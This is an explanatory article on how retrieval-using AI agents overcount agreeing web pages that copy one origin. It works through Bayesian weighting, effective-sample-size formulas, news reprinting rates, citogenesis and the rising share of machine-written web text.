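# Teaching retrieval-using AI agents to discount evidence copied from a common origin

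## What copied evidence is and how an agent comes to miscount it

A retrieval-using agent is a language model that searches for documents, reads them and bases its answer on them. Examples include chat assistants that answer with links to web pages and "deep research" products that write long reports from hundreds of pages. Such an agent often finds the same claim on many pages. Whether those pages support the claim better than a single page would depends on where each one got it, but it is natural to assume that they do.

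Suppose a user asks when a small town's suspension bridge opened, and the agent finds five pages that give 1931: an article in the local newspaper, a hotel's page on nearby sights, the tourist board's site, a travel blog and an online encyclopedia. The newspaper's reporter got the year from a retired engineer who remembered the opening, and the other four pages copied the newspaper, directly or through one another. The agent answers "1931", cites all five pages and adds that multiple sources confirm the date, although they all depend on the engineer's memory and would all be wrong if he misremembered the year.

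The bridge example is invented, but the pattern is common enough. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant run by the Chinese company Tencent. Every answer had passed an automatic correctness check, yet 33.2% cited several web addresses that led back to one origin. The paper illustrates the problem with four runs of an agent that all correctly answer a question with the year 1945. One run cites two pages with separate origins, and another cites three pages with the same origin. In the other two, the agent finds a page that contradicts the answer and either ignores it or cites it as support. A grader that checks only the final answer gives all four runs full marks.

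### How the agent reads, and where origins drop out

The model writes a query, and a search engine returns a ranked list of results. Software then places text from those results in the model's context, which is the text the model works from when it generates an answer. The model may search several more times before writing an answer with citations.

*Web search tool*, a page in Anthropic's Claude Platform Docs for developers who use its Claude models, lists what a search returns: a web address, a title, the page's content and a "page age", the date the site was last updated. No field records where the page got its facts. The search logs that Zhao and colleagues used have more fields, including a publication time and a rating of each site's authority, but none for the origin of a page's facts.

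By that stage, much of the evidence of where the text came from is already gone. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) describe how newspapers remove the dateline and the agency's credit from a news agency's story, and cut the text, before they reprint it. The hotel in the example did something similar when it dropped the words "as the newspaper reported". Dates are a weak substitute for the missing attribution. If the newspaper has since moved its archive to a new website, the original article may look like the newest of the five pages.

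More evidence of copying is lost inside the agent. In recent versions of Anthropic's tool, the model writes code that filters the results before they reach its context. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a larger design, in which one agent plans the searches and a team of "reader" agents extracts the information specified in the plan from the documents in batches. If the plan specifies the opening year, the readers will return "1931" five times, but they will probably leave out the line at the foot of the blog post that thanks the newspaper, because it doesn't give the year.

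When agents pass summaries to one another, each summary can omit where the evidence came from. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports an experiment in which the agreement of several agents looked like confirmation but came from a single feed they had all read. Acceptance of rumours stayed above 50% whether the agents took a majority vote or left the decision to a judge, even though the judge could see the original material.

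An agent can miscount evidence even when nobody has copied it, because software may present one document as several. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words from a single document, in the same order, once as one record and once as four. Splitting the words into four records raised their influence on the models' choice between two opposite answers by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions.

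The answer is the last place where information about a common origin is lost. A citation in Anthropic's tool carries an address, a title and at most 150 characters of the cited page. For the bridge, the user sees five links and five snippets containing "1931", just as they would if five sources had confirmed the year independently.

### The vocabulary, applied to the bridge

Each of the five pages is a *report*, a document or passage that states a claim. The *origin* is the observation or first document from which the claim ultimately derives, in this case the engineer's recollection. Some papers call it an "evidence root". The *lineage* is the path from the origin to the page the agent reads. The blog's lineage might run from the engineer to the newspaper, then to the hotel, then to the blog.

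A *copy* is a report that repeats another, word for word or not, and adds no new observation. The hotel pasted the newspaper's paragraph, the tourist board trimmed it, and the blogger had a language model reword it, which makes the blog post a *rewrite*. When a program compares pages and links some of them as copies, the linked group is a *chain*. A chain is only the program's estimate. Metales and colleagues note that their chains are clusters of near-duplicates and are not guaranteed to match the true lineage.

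*Corroboration* is support from a report whose evidence was gathered separately. If the agent also found a printed programme from the opening day in the county archive, and it gave 1931, the programme would corroborate the newspaper. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives an example from finance. Three analysts predict that a firm will default, one based on its audited accounts, one on payment data from its banks, and one on interviews with its suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction with different and detailed arguments, all drawn from one credit-rating report. Both groups are unanimous, but only the first group's predictions corroborate one another.

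*Source dependence* means that two reports share an origin or a cause of error, so their agreement proves less than it seems to. Reports with separate origins can still share a cause of error. A second engineer, interviewed years later by a different reporter, is a separate witness, but if both engineers went to an anniversary party that the town held in the wrong year, they may well make the same mistake.

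All of these terms apply to one claim at a time. The blogger copied the bridge's opening year but may have measured its width in person, which would make the blog an origin for the width. Labelling whole websites as "copiers" would discard any such measurement. Liu and colleagues include this in their definition, under which two articles can share a measurement for one claim and carry separate evidence for another. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, likewise allow a single report to inherit old evidence and introduce new evidence.

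### Wording, derivation, independence and truth

Metales and colleagues distinguish four properties: whether two reports have similar wording, whether one derives from the other, whether their authors gathered evidence separately, and whether the claim is true. Much confusion comes from measuring one of these and drawing a conclusion about another.

Similar wording is the easiest to measure, but it is an unreliable guide to the rest. There are few ways to write "The bridge opened in 1931", so a historian with the county archive and a reporter with an interview could produce that sentence independently. The blogger's rewrite may share hardly a phrase with the newspaper and still contain nothing new. Better methods of comparing texts help only up to a point. Bara proves that no rule can be right in every case if its only inputs are the reports and how reliable each one is. Two identical reports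 deserve more confidence if their authors worked separately than if one copied the other, but the text is the same either way.

Two reports can be neither derived from one another nor gathered separately, as when newspapers agree in advance to print the same lie. Metales and colleagues call this collusion. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a proposal for agents with long-term memory, gives a strict rule for independence. Two items count as independent only if each has at least one known and acceptable origin and they have no origin in common. Under that rule, the encyclopedia page cannot corroborate anything if it gives no source for its date. The rule is sensibly cautious, but it still does not establish independence because, as Bara notes, two documents with different recorded origins may depend on a common source that nobody wrote down, like the anniversary party.

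Whether a claim was copied is a separate question from whether it is true. A copy of a true report is true, and several honest, independent witnesses can all be mistaken. An agent that knows five pages have one origin can judge how much weight to give their agreement, but it cannot conclude from this that the year they give, 1931, is wrong.

### Two opposite errors

*Overcounting* means gaining more confidence from dependent reports than their evidence warrants. In the mildest case, the agent gives the user the right year but with too much confidence. Overcounting does more damage when the evidence conflicts. If the opening-day programme gives 1932, an agent that counts pages finds five for 1931 and one for 1932, and will side with the engineer's memory over a document from the day itself.

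Copies of a single report can make a model much more likely to accept a false claim. Metales and colleagues asked language models to judge claims about invented people, so the models had little to go on besides the reports. When shown one report, Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, accepted 6% of the false claims, and Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21%. With three identical reprints under the names of three outlets, those figures rose to 71% and 90%.

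*Over-discounting* is the reverse error of treating reports that carry separate evidence as copies, which deprives the user of good evidence. If the programme and the newspaper both give 1931 in similar words, and the agent dismisses one as a reprint, it will present the date as doubtful even though two separate lines of evidence support it. Cutting pages into records can also cause this error. When Liu and colleagues packed their 160 words from four separate sources into one record, the words lost 9 to 32 points of influence.

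A related mistake is to give a single origin too little weight. Metales and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, that all the reports in front of it were reprints of one wire story. It then accepted none of the claims, true or false. Given a single report with no such note, it had accepted 64% of the false claims and nearly the same share of the true ones. The reprints should together have counted as much as one report, but the model treated the note as a warning and gave them less weight than that. Bara adds that several readings of one document can each bring out something the others missed, so reports with a shared origin are sometimes worth a little more than one report.

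Because the errors run in opposite directions, a general distrust of agreement will not correct them. Huang and colleagues require that an agent's confidence stay the same when a report merely relays old evidence, and that it change by the proper amount when a new observation arrives, however many relays came before. An agent that has learned to ignore agreement meets only the first requirement. For the same reason, one remedy will not suit every model. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) say in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* that the value of the usual fix, an instruction to count each source once, depends on how the model weighed the reports without it.

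### Two older versions of the problem

*Citogenesis* is the loop in which an unsourced claim gets into a published source that people then cite as proof of the claim. The word first appeared in Randall Munroe's 2011 xkcd comic *Citogenesis*. In the comic, somebody writes on Wikipedia that a future US energy secretary designed the "scroll lock" key. A rushed writer repeats the claim in an article, an editor cites the article on Wikipedia, and other writers spread the claim further because it now seems properly sourced. The citation itself is misleading, a problem that counting copies does not address. An agent that checks an encyclopedia's footnote for a date finds a real newspaper article giving that date, but no sign that the newspaper took it from the encyclopedia.

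*Truth discovery* is a branch of database research that studies how to decide which value to believe when many sources disagree about the same items. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues explained why a majority vote is a bad way to decide. In their example, three independent sources list the employers of five researchers, and voting gets four right and leaves the fifth undecided. When two more sources are added that copy the least accurate of the three, one of them with a small change, the vote gets three of the five wrong. They also warned against treating resemblance as proof of copying. Booksellers such as Barnes & Noble and Borders list nearly the same details for a book because the details are correct, so a system that made this inference would penalise sources for being accurate.

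### The order of work

Someone building or judging an agent first has to work out how confident five reports with one origin should make it, because a test needs a right answer. They also need to know what kind of copying the agent will meet, since a set of word-for-word reprints is a poor test of an agent whose search results are mostly rewrites. Testing has to come before repair because how much a repair helps depends on how well the model already does. The builder then needs a way to detect which reports share an origin, whether by comparing their wording, finding mistakes they have in common, or tracing a claim back through earlier reports. Only then can the builder correct the count by changing what the model sees and, where that falls short, by training the model to weigh reports by origin.

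## Deciding how much a dependent report should count

When an agent finds five pages that date the bridge to 1931, its confidence in that date should match the probability that someone would reach by applying Bayes' rule with full knowledge of how each report came about. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a claim after new evidence by multiplying the old odds by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In simple cases anyone can calculate the resulting probability, which is the target for training and testing the agent.

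### The sum for copies and for independent reports

Suppose the bridge opened in either 1931 or 1932 and, before searching, the agent has no reason to prefer either year, so the odds for 1931 start at 1 to 1. Suppose also that any report with evidence of its own is right 70% of the time. Such a report is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as likely to give 1931 if the bridge opened that year as if it opened in 1932. One report of 1931 therefore raises the odds to 2.33 to 1, a probability of 0.70.

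Suppose a second page also gives 1931. If it is an exact copy, it repeats the original's year whether that year is right or wrong. Its report is therefore equally likely in both cases, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 0.70. If its author gathered the evidence separately, the report multiplies the odds by 2.33 again, to 5.44 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.845. A third independent report raises it to 0.927.

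The calculation is easier in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because you add log-odds instead of multiplying odds. The natural logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85, so an independent report of 1931 adds 0.85, a copy adds nothing, and an independent report of 1932 subtracts 0.85.

| Reports giving 1931 | Log-odds if all copy one original | Probability | Log-odds if all are independent | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
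| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 0.845 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 2.54 | 0.927 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 4.24 | 0.986 |

If all five pages come from the engineer's memory, an agent that treats them as independent will be nearly 99% sure when it should be 70% sure. The same mistake can reverse the answer when evidence conflicts. Suppose the agent also finds the opening-day programme, which gives 1932, and that such documents are right 90% of the time. The programme adds log-odds of 2.20 against 1931. The total for 1931 is then 0.85 − 2.20 = −1.35 (a probability of 0.21) if the agent counts the engineer once, but 4.24 − 2.20 = 2.04 (a probability of 0.88) if it counts him five times.

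In all these cases, a new report should count for the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Both probabilities are conditional on the reports already in hand. Bara uses a closely related definition for reports that should count for nothing. Given the reports R already admitted, a report Z is worthless when I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, which means that Z adds no information about the truth Θ once R is known. Bara calls such a report an "epistemic Sybil extension", after the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a computer network poses as many.

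### What the reports alone leave open

Bara uses the two cases above to prove that the reports alone cannot determine the correct probability. A rule given only two reports of 1931, each right 70% of the time, must return the same probability in both cases, but the correct answers are 0.700 and 0.845. The best compromise is the midpoint, about 0.772, which is off by 0.072 in both cases. Any other number has a larger error in one of them. Choosing the number at random doesn't help, because the expected error in at least one case is still 0.072 or more.

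For two reports that are each right with probability p, the unavoidable error is p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (2[p² + (1 − p)²]). The error grows with more reports. With five reports and p = 0.7, the correct answer is 0.70 if they share an origin and 0.986 if they are independent, so the best compromise is wrong by 0.143 in either case.

An agent can do better on average if it knows how common copying is. Suppose half of all pairs of pages like these consist of an original and its copy. If a pair agrees on 1931, Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.753 that the date is correct. This is lower than the halfway figure because an agreeing pair is 63% likely to be an original and its copy, since copies always agree and independent reports sometimes don't. An agent that answered 0.753 every time would be well calibrated over many pairs, though that would not be the right probability for any individual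 pair. The agent also could not have learned the rate of copying from the two reports.

Bara ranks three kinds of side information that could help an agent: a verified list of each report's origins, a graph of which reports derive from which, and a graph together with a probability model of how the reports' errors are related. If two reports are either independent or exact copies, the agent only needs to know reliably whether the second author copied the first. In messier cases, a graph can show that two reports share an origin, but not how much the second one adds. With the probability model as well, the agent can work this out by applying Bayes' rule in the ordinary way. Bara's experiments confirm that similar wording can't replace such information.

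Lineage records can leave out sources. If agents give extra weight to independent pages, a publisher gains by hiding where a story came from. Even an accurate record can be incomplete. For example, a language model asked to reword a page may correct a date using what it learned in training. The rewrite then contains information that the original lacked, but the record lists only the original.

### Several readings of one document

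Counting each origin once is right for exact copies but not in general, because separate readings of one document can each add information. Suppose the opening-day programme is faded and the last digit of the year is hard to read. Two historians examine it separately, and both read 1931. The second reading makes a misreading less likely, so it deserves some weight. But it doesn't help rule out that the town postponed the ceremony after the programme had gone to the printer, in which case both historians would be wrong.

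The data-processing inequality, a standard result, implies that reports derived only from one origin cannot together contain more information about the truth than the origin does. A single report may contain much less, and later reports can add some of the missing information.

How much they recover is easiest to calculate for a numerical quantity, such as the length of the bridge. In Bara's model, the document is off by a random amount with variance σ² (the average squared error), and each reader adds a separate error with variance ν². When an agent averages m readings, the readers' errors partly cancel, and the variance they contribute falls to ν²/m. The document's error is the same in every reading, so averaging doesn't reduce it, and the average has variance σ² + ν²/m.

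Write v for the variance of a single report, σ² + ν², and r for the correlation between the errors of two reports, which in this model is σ²/v. Then σ² = rv and ν² = (1 − r)v, and the variance of the average is

rv + (1 − r)v/m = v[1 + r(m − 1)]/m.

The average of n fully independent reports would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of reports:

n = m/[1 + r(m − 1)].

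Ten reports with r = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent reports. As the number of reports, m, grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which here is 2, so even a million readings of the document would not quite match two independent reports.

| Correlation r | 2 reports | 5 reports | 10 reports | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
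| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Counting each origin once is exactly right only when the reports are exact copies, as in the bottom row. This rule loses little evidence at r = 0.9 but discards most of it at r = 0.1.

Survey statisticians have long used this formula because ten interviews in one household reveal less about a country than ten interviews in different households. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of sources whose estimates have correlated errors is likewise equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low".

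The formula is exact only if the errors are normally distributed, equally large and equally correlated. For yes-or-no claims it is an approximation, and its result can be slightly too high. For three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 it gives 1.88, while Shao and colleagues calculate an exact value of 1.70 for reports that are right 65% of the time. Ten reports of 1931 with r = 0.5 therefore add roughly 1.8 × 0.85 = 1.54 to the log-odds, which gives a probability of 0.82. The probability would be 0.70 with ten exact copies and above 0.999 with ten independent reports.

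A similar ceiling applies to votes. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, pointed out that real jurors all see the same evidence, and that the truth affects their votes only through that evidence. In their model, the probability of a correct majority verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is typically below 1. If "beyond reasonable doubt" requires a higher probability than that, no jury can meet the standard, however large. Similarly, if the engineer's memory is right 70% of the time, a thousand careful readers of his interview will reach the correct year by majority vote about 70% of the time.

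### What happens when one document becomes 32 reports

Bara tested these predictions with more than 20,000 calls to a small Anthropic model of the Haiku class. The model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies, so it could not know the answers from training. Each memo gave the revenue from one part of the business as a figure, from another as a percentage of the first, and from a third as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to combine them into a total. Each memo's implied total differed from the company's true revenue by a random amount, as a real document's might.

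In an experiment covering 300 companies, Bara drew between 1 and 32 reports from a single memo and pooled them with a formula that treats reports as independent. The formula gives a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. It did so 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32. The range became much narrower while the estimate hardly improved, because going from one report to 32 cut the variance of the average's error by about 18%, while the formula's estimate of that variance fell 32-fold. With 32 reports, the typical error was 5.5 times the uncertainty calculated by the formula.

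Another experiment kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. When all 16 came from one memo, the simple formula's ranges contained the truth 40.0% of the time. A second formula had information about which reports shared a memo and used the effective number of reports, and its ranges contained the truth 86.0% of the time. The difference shrank as the number of memos rose, and both formulas scored 92.7% when every report had its own memo.

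The 86.0% is still short of 95%, which led Bara to another cause of dependence. The derivation above assumes that reading errors are independent, but instances of one model tend to make mistakes at the same step. If the reading errors have a pairwise correlation of γ, a share γ of their variance never averages out, so the variance of the average cannot fall below σ² + γν², however many instances read the memo. Bara estimated γ at 0.72 from the model's repeated readings of a separate set of 100 memos.

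That is high enough to change the count considerably. With Bara's estimates of the two variances, the correlation between reports, r, would be 0.33 if the model's mistakes were separate, and any number of readings of one memo would count as at most about three independent reports. Including the shared mistakes raises r to about 0.81 and lowers that limit to about 1.2, so sending one page to a dozen instances of a model adds very little to sending it to one.

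When Bara added γ to the pooling formula, the ranges contained the truth 94.0% to 95.3% of the time for every number of reports from 1 to 32. Bara labels this result exploratory because he decided to try the correction after the simpler formula had failed. The study also used only one small model and one kind of arithmetic puzzle. A larger limitation for agent builders is that formulas pooled the reports. The experiment therefore measures how much harm an agent would do by treating its reports as independent, but not whether language models do this when they weigh reports themselves.

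Using a different company's model for each reading should help, but probably less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. These were exam questions, so the figures cannot be applied to reading documents, but they do make it unsafe to assume that γ is zero between models from different companies.

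### Whether a copier's agreement ever adds weight

Philosophers disagree about whether a repeated claim carries extra weight when the person repeating it has thought about it first. Alvin Goldman argued in 2001 that a follower adds no evidence if he is just as likely to repeat his leader's opinion when it is false as when it is true. This holds even if he doesn't always repeat it. If he does so 80% of the time in either case, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and his agreement doesn't change the odds that the opinion is true. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* quotes Adam Elga, who calls it "completely uncontroversial" that a further opinion should count only to the extent that it is independent of those already counted.

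Jennifer Lackey disputed this in 2013. Barnett illustrates her argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checks the answer before copying it, or checks that Beth is good at logic, his agreement gives an onlooker some extra reason to trust the answer. Lackey agrees that he adds nothing if he copies blindly, but she attributes this to his irrational way of forming beliefs, so she sees no need for a general principle about dependence.

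Barnett answers with a case in which nobody copies and nobody is irrational. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, and one woman judges it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say "male" and the woman says "female", an onlooker who knows this should think the two answers equally likely, because the millions are in effect consulting one instrument. Barnett concludes that dependence is a matter of prediction, and that one opinion depends completely on another if an onlooker who knew the other could have predicted it with certainty. A million instances of one model that always read a page the same way would likewise count as one instrument.

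On this account, Lackey's careful copier is only partly dependent, and we can use the rule for weighing reports to calculate how much his report adds. Suppose the tourist board's editor checks the newspaper's year before using it, never changes a correct year, and catches half of the wrong ones. Given the newspaper's report, the board's page is certain to say 1931 if that is the true year and 50% likely to say it if not. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, which adds 0.69 to the log-odds and raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.82. A fully independent report would have raised it to 0.845, so a carefully checked copy can be nearly as informative. If the editor checks the year but never changes it, the ratio is 1 and the page adds nothing.

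Vetting the source works differently. Barnett argues that if an onlooker already knows Chad judged Beth reliable, learning that Chad then copied her adds no further evidence. An agent could easily double-count newspapers' trust in a news agency by rating the agency highly because many newspapers subscribe to it, then counting each reprint as a further endorsement.

Two more of Barnett's cases have close counterparts on the web. In one, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless it shows six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody could predict his answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not if Beth is reliable, yet he adds nothing for anyone who has seen Beth's answer. Likewise, a rewrite that garbles details at random differs from its original but contains no new evidence. In the other case, Dawn asks three friends who worked separately and adopts the majority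 answer. She may be the most reliable of the four, but her answer adds nothing for someone who has already heard the other three. Similarly, the weight of an encyclopedia article that summarises three independent sources depends on what else the agent has read. The article can stand in for all three sources if the agent has seen none of them, but it adds nothing if the agent has seen them all.

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and offers a qualified defence of "going by the numbers". Alexandra (2014) explains the reasoning in a review of Coady's later book, *What to Believe Now*. People who can't judge a claim may still be good at judging who is an expert. If most climate scientists accept the findings of a few colleagues, their choice of whom to believe is evidence, even if they never examined the data. Coady applies the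 same idea to rumours. People tend to pass on what they find plausible, so a widespread rumour has passed many people's checks for plausibility.

Alexandra finds the argument about experts persuasive and the one about rumours weak. People may find a claim plausible because it fits their prejudices, as when the blood libel, the false accusation that Jews murdered Christian children, spread through medieval Europe. But workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more accurate as they circulate. Alexandra thinks this is because the people who hear them have a stake in the truth, some of them know relevant facts, and they know which colleagues are unreliable.

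The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since each argument depends on whether people would have been less likely to repeat the claim if it were false. For most copied web pages, they probably would not have been much less likely to, though few pages show what their authors checked. Search makes the problem worse because an agent finds the sites that repeated a claim and misses those whose editors looked into it and dropped it. Ten repetitions might mean that ten editors checked the claim and all were satisfied, or that hundreds considered it and only the ten least careful published it.

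Dependence does not always weaken evidence. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) reviews the case of an instrument that may or may not work. Two matching readings from one instrument share its faults, but they also make it less likely that the instrument is producing noise. Depending on how reliable the instrument seemed beforehand, a repeat reading can be worth more than a reading from a second instrument. The review also distinguishes three situations that can produce matching reports: the sources saw the same evidence, they talked to one another, or they had the same training. Each needs a different calculation, and measuring how often the sources agree does not show which situation applies.

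Pilditch and colleagues also argue that the usual Bayesian tools, which work for a handful of sources, cannot represent a network whose members exchange information with one another. Much of the web is such a network. Exact targets are therefore available mainly for tests in which the builder writes the reports and decides who copied whom, how often each origin is wrong and which errors each copier would have caught. For pages found by a live search, an agent has to work from estimates, beginning with how common copying is.

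## Finding out how much retrieved material is copied

The best counts of copying come from news, where reprinting is routine. Metales and colleagues used a program to compare the wording of 200,000 randomly sampled English-language articles that 6,877 outlets published between 2017 and 2019. The program linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet.

The true share is higher, partly because the sample contained only about 28% of the archive, so it often included an article without its copy. If an article had one copy elsewhere in the archive, there was a 28% chance that the copy was also in the sample. With five copies, the chance that at least one was in the sample was 81%. The count therefore includes most of the widely reprinted stories but misses most of those that only one other outlet picked up. It also leaves out rewrites. When the researchers had three language models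 reword the same 200 articles, the program linked none of the new versions to the originals.

Most of the chains it found were short. Of 12,243 chains, 62% joined just two outlets, and only 165 joined more than ten.

### Kinds of copying in the news

Metales and colleagues sorted 150 of the linked pairs by how the shared text had spread. An AI assistant drafted the labels, and two members of the team then labelled some of the pairs themselves without seeing the drafts. The two always agreed on whether a pair was really dependent. They agreed less often on the kind of dependence, partly because newspapers with the same owner often carry the same agency story, so the pair fits two labels.

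| Kind | How the two pages came to match | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wire copy | Both outlets ran the same news-agency story | 52 |
| Same owner | Two titles of one media group shared an article | 40 |
| Syndication | An outlet licensed a column or other non-agency text | 22 |
| Press release | Both outlets reproduced the same release or statement | 8 |
| Aggregator | A site republished another outlet's article | 1 |
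| Detector error | The pages shared only boilerplate, such as a login notice | 27 |

An agent that looked only for a news agency's name could miss more than half of the 123 real cases. Shared ownership accounts for a third of them, and a builder can look up who owns a newspaper without comparing any text.

Press releases are probably much more important than the eight pairs suggest, since the program detects a release only when two outlets keep most of its wording. Metales and colleagues cite a 2008 study of British national newspapers by Lewis and colleagues, which found that most press articles, far more than 18.9%, relied wholly or mainly on agency copy or public-relations material. The figure is probably higher partly because Lewis and colleagues counted stories that relied on such material even if reporters had reworded it.

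### Sources for things that do not exist

Citogenesis can produce a long list of sources for a claim that never had any evidence behind it, whereas a reprinted agency story at least leads back to a reporter who had some. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a nonexistent academic paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar.

The loop can begin with an ordinary mistake, such as an author merging two real papers into one reference. Google Scholar can't match the reference to any document, but it may still create a record with a title and a citation count. Other authors see the record and cite the paper, which raises the count. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT whether one such paper existed, it answered that the paper was real and pointed to a page from another journal that had cited it. The paid version sometimes found a social-media post exposing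 the error, but its answer changed with the wording of the question.

Language models can speed this loop up, but they didn't start it. Some papers that cite the non-existent one are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, though Tay warns that the journals are poor and the dates may be wrong. Tay also cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it, and that the rest probably copy the reference from another bibliography.

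There are now many more such references to copy. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers against bibliographic databases. Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the rise above the unmatched rate from before language models. By August 2025, this excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology preprint site, to 1.91% on SSRN, a site for working papers in the social sciences and law. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

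Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version. A growing number of titles that match no real publication already appear in other papers' reference lists. Some of those papers may have copied the reference, and in others a language model may have invented the same title again.

Counting the 43 citations as one would still give them too much weight, so a better check is to look for the cited paper itself. According to Tay, the scholarly databases OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not create records for references they cannot match, so an agent that searches them is less likely to mistake a citation for a paper.

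### How much of the web machines write

The amount of machine-written text is a rough guide to how much dependence between sources an agent could overlook. When a language model rewrites another web page, comparing the wording will probably not reveal the copying. Two pages by the same model may also share a mistake from its training, though neither copied the other. The guide is rough because some machine-written pages are not copies, such as when a plumber asks a model to write up services that nobody has described before.

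*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, estimated how much web text is AI-written by running a detector called Open Pangram on English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used two detectors on 5.1 million pages in all languages from the same archive, and corrected the results for machine text the detectors missed and human text they wrongly flagged.

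Other studies looked only at new material. Dolezal and colleagues sampled websites from the Internet Archive, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Graphite, a firm that advises companies on search rankings, examined articles and "listicles" in Common Crawl. It counted an article as AI-generated if a detector attributed at least half of the content to AI, according to eWeek's *AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans*. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites by testing 15 pages from each.

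| Study | What it counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, in all languages | August 2026 | about 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites | mid-2025 | about 35% |
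| Graphite | New English-language articles and listicles | November 2024 | 50.3% |
| He and Govindan | New English-language sites that are mostly machine-written | January–July 2026 | 20.9% |

The figures differ mainly because they cover pages of different ages. Much of the web predates ChatGPT, so the share among all pages is bound to be lower than the share among new ones. The figure of "over a third" covers only pages with a publication date in their code. Pew Research Center says in its description of the method that just 10% to 15% of pages have one, and that these pages are not a random selection.

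Two studies of Common Crawl, a month apart, put the share of AI text at 10% and 24%. Visokay and colleagues, who reported the higher figure, corrected for machine text that the detectors missed, which probably explains part of the gap. They also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which are common in the archive. Age does not explain the gap. Language doesn't either, since the lower figure covers only English pages, where Visokay and colleagues found more AI text than on pages in other languages.

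Graphite's figure is the highest partly because it covers articles and listicles, which companies mass-produce to attract visitors from search engines. Common Crawl also lacks some human writing. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) points out that some paywalled sites block it, and people presumably wrote most of what is behind the paywalls. The other studies that use Common Crawl share this bias.

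The figure from He and Govindan, by contrast, is too low, because their detector misses text from the newest models. In September 2026 they made 67 sites with an updated version of Wix's AI website builder, and the detector recognised none of them.

Where machine-written pages are concentrated matters more to an agent than the average. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many well-connected sites link to them. They found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, and on 27.5% in the bottom tier of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. An agent answering a question about a small town's bridge would mostly find pages from the bottom tier.

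### What search engines pass on

Search engines filter out little machine-written material. In 2025, He and Govindan sent Bing 10,000 how-to questions, and for 43.8% of them, at least one of the top ten results came from a mostly machine-written site. Of the sites the researchers could classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written, and Bing ranked these only slightly lower than the rest.

Many of these sites also share an owner. He and Govindan found 18 that together had published over 290,000 posts and sent their advertising income to one account. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. An agent that found the same cooking time on three of them would see three sites and three authors. The newspapers that Metales and colleagues studied also had shared owners, but anyone can look those up, whereas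 connecting these sites required matching their advertising codes.

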